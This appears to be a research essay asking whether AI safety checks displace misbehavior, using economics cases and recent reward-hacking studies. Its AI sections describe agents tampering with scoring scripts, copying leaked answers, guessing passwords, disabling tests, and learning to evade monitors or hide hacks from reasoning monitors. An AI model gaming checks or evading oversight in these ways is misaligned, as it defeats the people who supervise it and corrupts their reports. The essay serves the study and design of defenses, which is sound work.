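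In Mexico, Ford installed Lojack, a hidden transmitter, in certain new models in four states. Its dealers advertised this in the local media, so thieves knew which cars to avoid. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, analyzed thefts that insurance companies recorded from 1999 to 2004. The risk of theft for the protected cars fell by 48%, or 119 thefts a year. The program also displaced some thefts to states without it, where thefts of the same models rose by 22 a year, equal to about 18% of the reduction.

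Gonzalez-Navarro did not use the other states as a comparison group, because thefts might have moved there. The estimates compare theft before and after the program began, allowing for trends within each state. They would be wrong if something else had changed the theft risk for those models at the same time. There was no clear shift in thefts to other models, perhaps because thieves were stealing to order for the parts market.

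Publicized protection still reduced thefts by about 97 a year overall, so it was worthwhile. But the benefit came from the protected cars, and the program harmed some other owners, whereas hidden protection in the United States benefited owners who had not bought it. The two programs also differed in country, price and coverage, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of visibility.

### Air rules and pollution elsewhere

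When the US Clean Air Act tightens limits on a factory's smoke, the factory could release the same waste into a river or bury it. Greenstone (2003), in *Estimating Regulation-Induced Substitution*, found little evidence of this among iron and steel plants from 1987 to 1997.

A later study, *Regulation-Induced Pollution Substitution* (Gibson, 2019), reached the opposite conclusion. It used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal record of emissions that plants report themselves, and found that water emissions at regulated plants rose by 105%. That percentage alone doesn't show how much of the cut in air pollution moved into water, since doubling a small discharge into a river may offset only a little of a large cut in smoke. Steel plants may also have had fewer ways to shift their pollution than plants in other industries.

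Pollution can also move to another plant. In a 2016 draft, Gibson estimated that firms offset 57% of the reductions at their regulated plants by polluting more at their unregulated ones. *Intrafirm Leakage* reports a full offset under the ozone rules, counting plants that firms moved out of regulated areas. A researcher who looked only at water and soil near the regulated plant would have missed this. Likewise, if false reports don't increase after a company adds an approval gate, harmful file edits may still have increased.

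### Conditions for large displacement

There are only a few of these cases, and economists may have chosen several of them because a loophole was obvious. They are better evidence of what makes displacement large than of how often it happens.

Displacement was largest where another route served the same purpose at an acceptable cost. In Ecuador, inventing a dollar of costs lowers taxable profit exactly as much as hiding a dollar of revenue, and both go on the same form. In Mexico, a thief who needed parts for a particular Ford could find the same model in another state, but a different model was no use. Philippine importers could have split their goods into shipments worth less than $500, but Yang found almost no increase in such shipments, probably because packing and freight would have cost too much.

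Whether misbehavior moves elsewhere also depends on its payoff. Customs inspections made one way of avoiding duty harder but left the duty in place, and the goods with the most duty at stake moved most. Lojack made stealing cars less rewarding in general, because any stolen car might lead the police to the thief or the buyer. Reducing the payoff for only one party may not be enough. *Displacing corruption* describes a tariff cut that reduced bribes for evading tariffs by 60%. Importers had less reason to cheat, but officials still wanted the income, and some turned from collusion to extortion. The average bribe per transaction rose by 70%.

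Predictability helps people avoid a check, but keeping part of the check secret doesn't always prevent displacement. In the first round of Ecuador's messages, the tax authority did not reveal its revenue figure. Firms that raised their reported revenue closed only 36 cents of each dollar of the gap, and they still added 94 cents of costs for each dollar of revenue they added. They did not know how much the authority knew about their revenue, but they could reasonably expect it to struggle to verify their costs. Car thieves in Boston had no safe alternative, because any car might have had a transmitter. By the same reasoning, a company would gain little from hiding the exact rules of its database gate if the agent could tell that nobody reviews the maintenance script.

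## Why would an AI agent's misbehavior move?

A safety check could move an agent's misbehavior in at least three ways. When the check blocks one path to the agent's goal, the agent may look for another. Training may favor models that misbehave where the check doesn't apply. The people who work with the agent may also loosen the check or avoid it. Evidence for one mechanism doesn't show that the others occur, and a remedy for one may not fix the others.

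### Rerouting within a task

If the employee in the database cleanup refuses a command that deletes old accounts in bulk, the model still has the instruction to remove those accounts. It plans again, and its options include the unreviewed maintenance script. The model itself has not changed. It may treat the refusal as an ordinary error, like a dropped connection, without trying to defeat a safety measure.

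Agents often keep going when they are stuck. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took solvable software repairs and made many of them impossible to finish without outside help, for example by setting the source folder to read-only. They tested eight models with a limit of 80 steps. After 7.5 steps on average, agents on the impossible tasks had enough evidence that they were stuck, but they then made about 39 more tool calls. In 3.89% of these runs, they made an unsafe request, such as guessing an administrator's password or disabling a test.

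Every unsafe request came after the agent had that evidence. But most of an average run also came after that point, so most of the requests would have fallen there by chance, though probably not all. The researchers then added a tool that ended the run and asked a person for help, along with instructions for using it, and the share of runs with a late unsafe request fell to 0.68%. This suggests that many of the requests were attempts to finish the blocked task. Unsafe requests did not fall for Claude Haiku 4.5, however. The obstacles were faults in the computer environment, and an agent might respond differently to a person's refusal.

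How the harness presents a refusal may also affect where misbehavior moves. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested 13 open models, all much smaller than the leading ones, in *Same Error, Different Recovery*. They found that the same error feedback could lead to different next actions depending on where it appeared in the conversation. If this holds for approval gates, two companies with the same model and rules could see different amounts of rerouting if their harnesses place refusals differently.

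### Selection during training

Selection changes the model itself, usually through reinforcement learning. In a common version, the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same task. It then makes attempts that scored above the average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at the cleanup, and a program scores them by counting the remaining duplicates. Two attempts merge records properly but miss some, and earn 0.6 each. The third uses a forbidden command to delete both copies of each duplicate, and the fourth edits the script that counts duplicates, so both earn 1. The developers then add a penalty that cuts the reward to 0 for any attempt that uses a forbidden command. The table shows the effect on these invented scores.

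| Attempt | Reward without penalty | Compared with average | Reward with penalty | Compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper merge (two attempts) | 0.6 | −0.20 | 0.6 | +0.05 |
| Forbidden command | 1 | +0.20 | 0 | −0.55 |
| Edited counting script | 1 | +0.20 | 1 | +0.45 |

The penalty has the effect the developers wanted, since proper merging now scores above average. But it also more than doubles the advantage of editing the script. The next version of the model may therefore edit the script more often, without any intent to avoid a check.

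*Maco-RL* (2026) reports a training run in which models sometimes recovered code from copies left on the computer instead of writing it themselves. They did this in 12.33% of all attempts at one set of coding tasks, but in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a positive reward. Training on those rewards would have favored the exploit, so the developers removed the copies.

Training can reinforce only what the model tries. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training shapes AI behavior, points out that many current models probably don't learn some profitable hacks because they never try them during training. If none of the four attempts had edited the counting script, the penalty would have favored only proper merging. Selection therefore tends to move misbehavior toward exploits that already occur occasionally during training.

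Developers also select when they decide which model to release. A company that tests several models and keeps the one with the fewest refused commands may end up with one that writes more false reports, if it doesn't check the reports as well.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tested whether repairing a scoring system would stop a model from exploiting it in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained a language model to reply to patients as a clinical counselor. A reward model, trained to predict which replies psychologists would prefer, scored the replies. The scores kept rising, but performance on a separate counseling benchmark eventually fell. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%.

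The researchers then trained the reward model on about 15,000 new examples, each pairing a good reply with one that contained a known exploit, and trained the counselor again. The counselor's benchmark performance still rose and then fell, and most of the exploits were new. We would expect this result from selection, but some of the change may be ordinary variation between training runs. In a separate experiment with longer conversations, the exploits only partly matched those from the first run.

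*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes a similar risk when developers correct one bias at a time. If a reward model gives higher scores to answers that are long, flattering or confident, penalizing length may lead the trained model to flatter users more or sound more certain.

Selection doesn't always push behavior away from the stage that developers score. Baldo and colleagues also trained a model to write stories, using a reward model that scored only the stories, not the reasoning before them. The share of reasoning passages that named the web forum the prompts came from still rose from 1% to 59%. If the effects of penalties also spread to unscored stages, a control at one stage could reduce misbehavior at others, which would be a diffusion of benefits.

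Selection can also make rerouting more common. If developers reward only finished tasks, an agent that finds a way around an obstacle is rewarded more often than one that stops and asks for help. Chen and colleagues suggest that this kind of training explains why agents persist for so long.

### People who work around the check

An approval gate also changes how people spend their time. Suppose an employee has 30 minutes a day to oversee the cleanups and used to spend them reading ten final reports. The gate now holds 50 commands a day, and each takes 30 seconds to review. That leaves five minutes, enough to read one report and part of another. The agent may write no more false reports than before, but the employee will catch fewer of them.

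The employee may also set the harness to approve all commands of a certain kind, or run the cleanup on a linked database that has no gate. Automatic approval lets forbidden commands through again at the stage the gate was meant to protect, so the control has failed there. Moving the work to the other database is displacement, because the gate caused the violations there. Developers can similarly weaken a check by exempting a whole class of commands after users complain about false alarms.

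If people are the cause, the problem should get worse as the check becomes more burdensome, especially when most of the commands it holds turn out to be harmless. There should also be evidence beyond the agent's behavior, such as shorter review times, wider permissions and more work on systems without a gate.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

If the model stays the same, rerouting should appear as soon as the company turns the gate on and disappear when it turns the gate off. Selection should appear as a difference between versions of the model and remain when the gate is off. Neither test would detect human adaptation if the company fixed everyone's permissions and workload in advance.

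A company that trains its own models could test for rerouting and selection together. It would train two versions from the same starting point, penalizing only one for forbidden commands, and run both on copies of the database with and without the gate. The invented counts below are violations per 1,000 cleanups at stages other than acting.

| Model | Gate off | Gate on |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without the penalty | 30 | 45 |
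| Trained with the penalty | 42 | 60 |

Rerouting explains the rise from 30 to 45, and selection explains the rise from 30 to 42. Adding both increases to the original 30 would give 57, so a count of 60 would suggest that the penalty had also made the model slightly more likely to reroute. If the count rose further once employees could change the permissions, people would be the likely cause.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* made part of this comparison by giving the same tasks to DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero, a related model with more reinforcement learning. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports exploit rates of 0.6% and 13.9%, respectively, and calls the result suggestive. The result is evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward hacking, but it doesn't show displacement, because the two models did not differ in whether developers had penalized a particular exploit.

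Records of attempted violations would also help distinguish rerouting from selection. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that safety tests usually record whether a guardrail stopped the harm and seldom count the attempts. An agent that reroutes may still try a forbidden command in each new task, because it doesn't remember earlier refusals. After selection, such attempts should become rarer from one model version to the next.

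An agent may also reroute without first being refused, though. If its instructions mention that database commands need approval, it may go straight to the maintenance script. The company could detect this by leaving the notice out of a random half of the tasks and comparing how often the agent uses the script in each half.

### The multitask model

Economists have a formal explanation for why effort moves away from work that nobody measures. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) give the example that teachers paid according to their students' test scores might spend more time on the basic skills in the test and less on encouraging curiosity or teaching writing. Some may also manipulate the measure, as a South Carolina teacher did in 1989 by giving students answers to questions on a statewide test to improve a performance rating.

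In the model, a teacher puts effort *t₁* into basic skills and *t₂* into higher-order thinking. The employer can measure only the first, with some error, and pays a rate *α₁* for each unit of measured performance. Effort has a personal cost *C* to the teacher, such as fatigue. The teacher increases each kind of effort until the cost of one more unit equals the pay for it:

*αᵢ = Cᵢ*

Here *Cᵢ* is the extra cost of one more unit of effort on task *i*. Higher-order thinking earns no extra pay, so the teacher works on it only until more would be a burden. If both tasks draw on the same energy, more work on basic skills brings that point closer. The employer should allow for this loss when setting the rate:

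*α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))*

*B₁* and *B₂* are the employer's benefits from one more unit of effort on each task. *C₁₁* and *C₂₂* describe how quickly each task gets harder as the teacher does more of it, and *C₁₂* describes how much harder one task gets as the teacher does more of the other. The ratio *C₁₂/C₂₂* is therefore the amount of unmeasured effort the employer loses for each extra unit of measured effort. In the denominator, *r* is the teacher's aversion to risk and *σ₁²* is the variance of the measurement error. An increase in either lowers the best rate, because a teacher who dislikes uncertain pay must be paid more to accept it.

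Suppose the teacher is indifferent to risk, so *r* is zero and the denominator is 1. If *B₁* is 10, *B₂* is 8 and each unit of measured effort displaces half a unit of unmeasured effort, the best rate is 6. Without displacement, it would be 10. If *B₂* is 20, the best rate is zero. When the two kinds of effort are perfect substitutes, any reward for the measured task draws all the effort to it. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage is best in that case if the unmeasured work is essential.

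*C₁₂* can also be negative, meaning that work on one task makes the other easier. In the cleanup, reading the retention policy carefully helps the agent write both a permitted command and an accurate report, so rewarding good commands could improve reports too. But if the agent has few steps left and uses them to satisfy the gate, it may not check its report. The same gate could therefore cause displacement or a diffusion of benefits, depending on whether work on the command also helps with the report or uses up the steps needed to check it.

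*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applied this reasoning to AI. Developers can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but not for accommodating other drivers, so the car may neglect them. Wang and Huang (2026) formalize the argument in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. In their model, the agent gives an evaluated aspect of its work the weight *λR + (1 − λ)w*, where *w* is the aspect's true value, *R* is its weight in the evaluation, and *λ* is the degree to which the evaluation drives the agent's behavior. The agent gives an unevaluated aspect only *(1 − λ)w*.

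For example, if *λ* = 1/2 and *R* = *w* = 1, the weights are 1 and 1/2. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the agent puts 80% of its effort into the evaluated aspect, although an equal split would be best.

Wang and Huang also argue that coverage shrinks as agents gain tools, because each pair of tools can interact in a way that needs its own check. Five tools form 10 pairs, so there are 15 tools and pairs to check, while 20 tools form 190 pairs, which brings the total to 210. With one check per tool, coverage would fall from 33% to under 10%. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since one inspection of the final database could catch errors from many combinations of tools.

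The multitask model fits selection better than rerouting, because training rewards correspond to the wages in the model. It also fits the employee at the gate, who may review less carefully if the company counts only finished cleanups. It explains neglect, such as a report the agent never checked, better than it explains a deliberate edit to the counting script.

### A worked choice model

A simple choice model with illustrative numbers can show why blocking the same stage might displace little misbehavior in one task and much more in another. In each task, the agent either works honestly or misbehaves at one stage, and the probability of each option is proportional to its weight. Misbehavior has a weight of 3 in the acting stage, 2 in planning and 1 in reporting. Honest work has a weight of 24 in an easier task but only 3 in a harder one, where it is less likely to succeed. The table gives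 the expected results for 270 tasks of each kind.

| Task | Acting | Planning | Reporting | Honest work | Total misbehavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, no block | 27 | 18 | 9 | 216 | 20% |
| Easy, block on acting | 0 | 20 | 10 | 240 | 11.1% |
| Hard, no block | 90 | 60 | 30 | 90 | 66.7% |
| Hard, block on acting | 0 | 90 | 45 | 135 | 50% |

In the easy task, the block stops 27 violations at the acting stage, and 3 more appear at other stages. The displaced share is 3 divided by 27, or 11.1%. In the hard task, the block stops 90 violations and 45 more appear at other stages, a displaced share of 50%.

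The difference arises because the agent divides the blocked attempts among the remaining options in proportion to their weights. Honest work has 24 of the remaining 27 units of weight in the easy task, but only 3 of 6 in the hard one. The displaced share depends on how attractive honest work is compared with the other kinds of misbehavior, not on how common misbehavior was at the blocked stage. Giving the agent an easy way to ask for help should reduce displacement. If that option had a weight of 12 in the hard task, the displaced share would fall from 50% to 16.7%.

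The model's main weakness is that it assumes all the alternatives are equally close substitutes for the blocked one. In the easy task, bad plans, false reports and honest work each increase by one ninth. A real agent that is still trying to delete the accounts is more likely to plan another way to delete them than to write a false report. If 15 of the 27 blocked attempts became bad plans and the rest became honest work, the displaced share would be 56%. If all 27 had been careless errors, the share could be zero. The model also can't produce a displaced share above 100%, like the main estimate for Philippine customs, or a diffusion of benefits.

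Averages can mislead a company in a similar way. If half of its cleanups are easy and half are hard, applying the model to the combined totals would predict a displaced share of 28%. The true share would be 41%, because most blocked attempts come from hard tasks, where honest work is least attractive.

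## Does reward hacking move when a loophole is closed?

Researchers can test these mechanisms directly in reward hacking by closing a loophole, running the same tasks again and counting the remaining exploits. Closing loopholes has clearly reduced hacking in models that are no longer training. The results are more mixed when a model continues to train after the repair. In some experiments, penalizing one exploit also reduced other exploits, but in other experiments the model kept hacking in ways the monitor missed.

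### Fixed models with shortcuts in reach

For *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman tested 13 models released in 2024 and 2025 on multi-step jobs, such as cleaning data, tracing a fault through server logs and speeding up a program. Each model worked as an agent on an isolated computer and had 15 minutes per task. The agent could solve each task honestly, but it could also take shortcuts because the files used for scoring were stored alongside its own, as in some public tests. Thaman sorted the exploits into six categories by applying fixed rules to the log of each run. The last column below matches each category to the closest of the five stages.

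| Category | What the agent does | Closest stage |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Takes answers from nearby files that are not part of the task | Reading inputs |
| Tampering | Edits the scoring program or other protected files | Changing stored state |
| Sequence manipulation | Fakes intermediate results to skip required work | Acting or reporting |
| Proxy gaming | Writes output that passes a format check but lacks the content | Reporting |
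| Special-casing | Tailors the solution to the tests it can see | Acting |
| Denial of evaluation | Crashes or stalls the scoring | Acting |

Sequence manipulation made up 31% of the exploits and leakage 24%. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log. It came across an index meant for the scoring program and copied the answers from it. When Thaman removed the index, o3 searched the log honestly. So a blocked agent doesn't always look for another exploit, though we can't tell from one case how often it does.

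Exploits were more common when honest work was harder. Thaman made a second version of each task with more data, tighter limits and more hidden checks, but kept the same shortcuts. Successful honest runs took a median of 23 tool calls on the hard versions and 12 on the standard ones. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, and the average across models doubled from 4.6% to 9.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had no exploits on the standard tasks but had rates of 1.8% and 1.2% on the hard ones. This fits the choice model, in which misbehavior grows as honest work becomes less attractive.

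Thaman also linked tasks into chains of up to seven steps, each using the previous step's results. Exploits rose sharply at the fifth step and then leveled off. In every type of job, the fifth step was the first that the scoring program checked against data hidden from the agent. Thaman suggests that agents take more shortcuts when they cannot verify their own work. This explanation is plausible, but each model attempted only five chains of each length, and the fifth step also involved a different kind of work. Either way, the hidden checks did not deter the agents, which had no record of getting caught in earlier runs.

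### Single defenses and their combination

Thaman then repeated the tasks with four defenses, first one at a time and then together.

| Defense | Exploit rate | Reduction in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | – |
| Isolated scoring and strict format checks | 3.8% | 2.7 |
| No access to files the task doesn't need | 4.1% | 2.4 |
| Verification of each step | 4.4% | 2.1 |
| Randomized file names or codes in intermediate results | 5.2% | 1.3 |
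| All four | 0.8% | 5.7 |

These figures can be used to test whether agents switch to another exploit when one is blocked. If they always did, each defense alone would barely lower the exploit rate, and the separate reductions would add up to nearly zero. Only the combined defenses would lower the rate much, because they would leave few alternatives.

If agents never switched, and each defense stopped a different set of exploits, the single reductions would add up to the combined reduction of 5.7 points. They can also add up to more than that. When either of two defenses would have stopped the same exploit, both get credit for it in the single tests, but the combination stops it only once. If the combination itself displaces little, the relationship is roughly:

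*sum of single reductions = combined reduction + overlap − displacement*

The reductions from each defense alone sum to 8.5 points, so overlap exceeds displacement by 2.8 points. This rules out full displacement but not partial displacement. The totals would be the same if the defenses blocked 8.5 points' worth of exploits and none reappeared in another form, or if they blocked 12 points' worth and 3.5 points' worth reappeared as other exploits, a displaced share of 29%.

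The displaced share can be at most 67%, however. Each defense could block at most the 6.5 points of exploits that existed, or 26 points across the four single tests. The net reduction was 8.5 points, so at most 17.5 of those 26 points could have reappeared. The share would be that high only if each defense blocked every original exploit by itself. That is very unlikely for a measure such as randomizing file names, so the true share is probably well below 67%.

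The 2.8-point gap is less certain than the conclusion about full displacement. The sum of the single reductions includes the baseline rate four times, and the combined reduction includes it once, so a half-point error in the baseline would change the gap by 1.5 points. Even with that error, the single reductions would be far from zero.

Exploit rates by category would be more informative than totals. If removing the extra files lowered leakage by 4 points and raised sequence manipulation by 1.6, the total would fall by 2.4 points. It would fall by the same amount if leakage dropped by 2.4 points and nothing else changed.

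The rules recognize only known types of exploit, so they could also have missed displaced ones. Thaman checked 50 runs that the rules had not flagged and found no missed exploits, but that result is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 6%, nearly as high as the baseline exploit rate. The defenses did not noticeably make the tasks harder, as the success rate was 83.2% without them and 82.8% with all four.

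### Patching rules while a model trains

The benchmark can detect rerouting but not selection, because its models did not learn from one run to the next. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) kept training a model while closing the loopholes it found. Their test, SocioHack, has 72 simulated rule systems. They based 32 on real regulations, such as drug patent law, and removed amendments that regulators later adopted to close loopholes. The other 40 contain planted loopholes, half in realistic settings and half in fictional worlds.

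In each round, the model read the rules and wrote strategies for scoring well under them. A second language model converted each strategy into actions, simulated the results and scored them. Whenever a strategy exploited a loophole, the system added a patch to the rules for the next round, and strategies that violated a patch earned nothing.

Across the 32 historical systems, the model's strategies exploited the loopholes that 61.25% of the real amendments had closed. In the drug patent simulation, the first patch, like a change Congress made in 2003, stopped companies from repeatedly delaying a generic competitor for 30 months. The next patches limited payments to competitors for staying out of the market, which the Supreme Court had opened to antitrust challenge in 2013. Later patches resembled bills that Congress had not passed. The patches came in the same order as the real reforms, but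 the model had probably read about these reforms in its original training text.

Much of the 61.25% did not depend on patching. The first strategy the model found in each system matched 44.37% of the amendments on average, because one strategy can exploit several loopholes at once. Later strategies added about 17 points.

The added discoveries seem to have come more from training than from the patches. When Liu and colleagues showed the growing list of patches to a model that did not train, it matched only 42.81% of the amendments. The same untrained model matched 53.75% when it generated all its strategies in one batch without seeing any patches. This favors selection over rerouting as the explanation.

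Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 to 100 rounds in five of the historical systems. The model kept finding new loopholes, but in most systems the highest score came early. Many later strategies scored lower and used an old mechanism in a form that satisfied the wording of the patch. Some of the apparent movement therefore came from loopholes that had never fully closed. The new loopholes the model did find often scored lower too, so the number of loopholes overstates how much the patches failed.

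It is also unclear how many of the new loopholes the model found because of the patches. None of the main comparisons included the same model trained without patches, so the model might have found some of these loopholes anyway. Unlike in an ordinary training run, the reward also encouraged novelty by giving a bonus to any strategy that beat the best score from earlier rounds.

The simulated setting is another limitation. The model wrote plans but never acted on a real institution. Language models scored the plans and decided which ones matched an amendment, and those judgments were fairly reliable. The matching model agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 cases, and reviewers accepted 89.8% of a sample of the actions the simulator inferred from the plans.

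Larger penalties did little to stop the search for loopholes. Liu and colleagues multiplied the penalties in the rules by up to 20, which delayed the first successful loophole but left the share of matched amendments almost unchanged. These penalties applied to bad outcomes already named in the rules, such as an airline suspending a traveler's account. A strategy that avoided those outcomes was not penalized, even if it defeated the purpose of the rules.

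*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a similar sequence of repairs at the technology company Xiaomi, which was training its commercial models to fix software. In early experiments, the model sometimes downloaded a newer release of the software and copied the published fix. Xiaomi removed leftover files that could reveal solutions and restricted network access, then had a separate agent search for remaining exploits. The agent found new exploits after each round of repairs, and Xiaomi continued until the agent found none that worked in any environment.

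An agent that searches for exploits will also find ones that were there from the start, so its discoveries are not necessarily evidence of displacement. The search eventually found no more exploits, which is the more useful result. Xiaomi still audited the model during training because it might discover shortcuts that the search had missed.

### Penalties that also reduced other exploits

Developers can leave a loophole in place and lower the reward for using it. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested this with an arithmetic puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file with the puzzle and another with a program that tests the answer. It can solve the puzzle or cheat by changing the target or the test. The training reward depends on the test, while the researchers separately check each answer against the original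 puzzle.

Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 15,600 worked examples from another model, about 1.2% of which contained cheating. After reinforcement learning, Qwen cheated on 96% of the puzzles, almost always by changing the test. A smaller model that had not seen the examples cheated on about 60%, always by changing the target. The loophole a model uses may therefore depend on what it has already tried or seen.

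The researchers then added a penalty *p* for cheating:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct solution that passes the test | 1 |
| Wrong solution that passes because of cheating | 1 − *p* |
| Solution that fails the test | 0 |

They tried penalties of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Even with the largest penalty, cheating brought a higher reward than failing, but cheating still fell below 20%, and the model kept getting better at solving the puzzles. One reason may be that a model that can solve most puzzles gets more reward from solving them than from cheating.

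Khalifa and colleagues also tested the trained model on two collections of ordinary programming problems, where it could cheat by copying the expected answers from the visible tests into its program. The training penalty had never covered this exploit. Yet as the penalty increased, the share of cheating solutions among those that passed the visible tests fell from 38% to 15% in one collection and from 14% to 3% in the other. This is a diffusion of benefits. Without a penalty, the model seems to have learned a general tendency to exploit tests, and the penalty limited how far it developed. The penalty did not remove the tendency entirely, since the model had cheated on only 3% of the first collection before this training.

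During training, however, there was no unguarded way to cheat. Every way of cheating on the puzzle required changing one of the two files, and comparing the files before and after could detect any change. The experiment doesn't show what would have happened if the penalty had covered only the test file. A company that penalizes forbidden database commands but ignores edits to the maintenance script is closer to that untested case.

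A fall in cheating also doesn't guarantee more honest work. When the researchers instead told the model not to change the tests, cheating fell quickly, but the stricter version of the instruction also reduced correct solutions to zero. Removing the cheating examples before reinforcement learning worked best, with cheating staying near zero and the model solving about 78% of the puzzles.

### Penalties from monitors that make mistakes

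In most real tasks, developers can't identify every hack by comparing two files. They have to rely on a monitor that makes mistakes, and training may favor the hacks it misses. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied this problem in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* by training a small model on programming exercises. The model could replace the function that ran the tests and so pass an exercise without solving it. They repeated each experiment ten times because training runs with the same settings can end very differently.

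Without a monitor, hacks eventually outnumbered correct solutions in every run. The researchers then penalized attempts flagged by a monitor, which was either a larger language model that judged the code or a probe, a small program that checks the model's internal activity for signs of hacking. With either monitor, most runs still ended in hacking.

A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it worked. Wong and colleagues created artificial monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time and made their mistakes at random. These did at least as well as the real monitors, even when the real ones had been more accurate at the start. A model can learn to exploit a monitor's mistakes only if they are consistent.

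In three of the runs with the language-model judge, the judge's accuracy fell by 43% during training. On the same runs, accuracy fell by 30% to 34% for three other judges that the model had never trained against. The model still used the same exploit, but it had shifted toward forms that all four judges were more likely to miss. A developer who counted only flagged attempts would have mistaken this shift for an improvement.

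Even random mistakes can leave hacking profitable. A program earned 0.5 points for running and 3 more for passing the tests, and the penalty took away 3. A hack that the monitor caught 90% of the time therefore earned 0.8 points on average:

*0.5 + 3 − (0.9 × 3) = 0.8*

An honest attempt earned about 1.25 points once the model could solve 35% of the exercises, allowing for false alarms on 10% of attempts:

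*0.5 + (0.35 × 3) − (0.1 × 3) = 1.25*

By the same arithmetic, hacking and honest work would earn equal reward at a success rate of 20%, the model's starting rate. Easier exercises should therefore reduce hacking, and they did. When the model could solve 49% of the exercises at the start, only 60% of unmonitored runs ended in hacking, and the hacking began about 70 training steps later on average.

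Small or infrequent penalties did not stop hacking at all. Larger penalties suppressed more hacking, but with the probe they also led to more evasion. In the most extreme setting, 40% of runs collapsed, with the model giving only wrong answers. When Wong and colleagues discarded flagged attempts instead of penalizing them, the model did not learn new ways to evade the probe, but it could still hack in ways the probe had missed from the start.

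They used these lessons to design better controls for two other tasks. In one, a medical chatbot could earn reward by agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis. In the other, a model could raise a biography's score by inventing facts. Combining easier problems with a more capable judge that had a lower threshold for flagging reduced wrongful agreement to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The same combination eliminated the increase in invented facts. An improved probe worked well for the chatbot but only slightly reduced hacking in the biographies. Careful design can therefore prevent much of the evasion, at least in small models with known loopholes.

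### Penalties on visible reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives developers a chance to catch a hack at the planning stage. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, 72% of exploits by models with visible reasoning came with an explicit rationale. A monitor that reads reasoning could catch many of those, but not the 28% that came without one.

Training against such a monitor risks changing the model's reasoning without changing its behavior. In an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025), which Khalifa and colleagues summarize, a model first learned to hack coding tasks openly. Under greater training pressure, its reasoning stopped revealing the hacks, but the model kept hacking at high rates.

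The displaced share would be misleading here because it counts flagged plans as misbehavior, when they are only a sign of it. Suppose a monitor flags 50 plans per 1,000 tasks before the penalty and 5 afterward, while the number of hacks in the code stays at 50. The displaced share is zero because misbehavior at the acting stage has not increased. Zero would normally be a good result, but in this case the penalty has prevented no hacks and has made them harder to find.

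Leaving a model's reasoning out of the reward may not fully protect it. Wong and colleagues cite later research suggesting that penalizing only the model's output can also make its reasoning less revealing. A control can therefore affect a stage that the developers deliberately left alone.

### Whether a removed behavior returns

A model that has stopped hacking may start again when developers train it for another purpose. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to misbehave, removed the behavior and then trained the models further. In one experiment, the models learned to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. The researchers counted how often a hint made a model switch from the correct answer to the wrong one.

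In GPT-OSS-20B, the larger of two models, this happened on 26.1% of questions before any of the training and on 70.3% after the model had learned to cheat. The table shows the rate after three methods of removing the behavior, and again after further training.

| Method of removal | Right after removal | After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples | After 2,000 examples of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
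| Fine-tuning on honest answers | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| Reinforcement learning that also starts from partly written cheating answers | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

Cheating roughly doubled after the unrelated training but stayed below half the original model's rate. In the smaller model, the effect of fine-tuning on honest answers lasted better, and the rate rose only from 3.9% to 4.5%. The larger increases in the last column are less surprising because the training examples used there directly taught the model to cheat again.

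The third method was the most durable for GPT-OSS-20B. In this method, He and colleagues gave the model the beginnings of old cheating answers and rewarded it for finishing them honestly. Standard reinforcement learning mostly trains a model on answers it currently gives, so a model that now rarely cheats gets little practice at stopping partway through a cheating answer.

In a second experiment, they trained GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code, and it then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions 29.5% of the time. Fine-tuning on safe answers reduced this to 3.83%, and the third method reduced it to 1.02%. Training on unrelated reasoning examples barely changed these rates.

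He and colleagues also tested whether the repaired models followed misleading hints, which the repair had not targeted. Hints misled the model repaired with the third method on 25.6% of questions, compared with 32.6% for the original model. The test used only 200 questions, but it showed no sign that suppressing harmful answers had pushed misbehavior into cheating.

The return of an old behavior is not displacement, though it can look like displacement if a developer adds a new control and retrains the model at the same time.

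### When repairs reduce hacking

In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that ad hoc patches are not enough because models and the systems that score them adapt to each other. The evidence for this is strongest when a model trains for a long time against a monitor with consistent blind spots. It is weaker for fixed models, where a single defense removed between a fifth and two fifths of the exploits in Thaman's tests.

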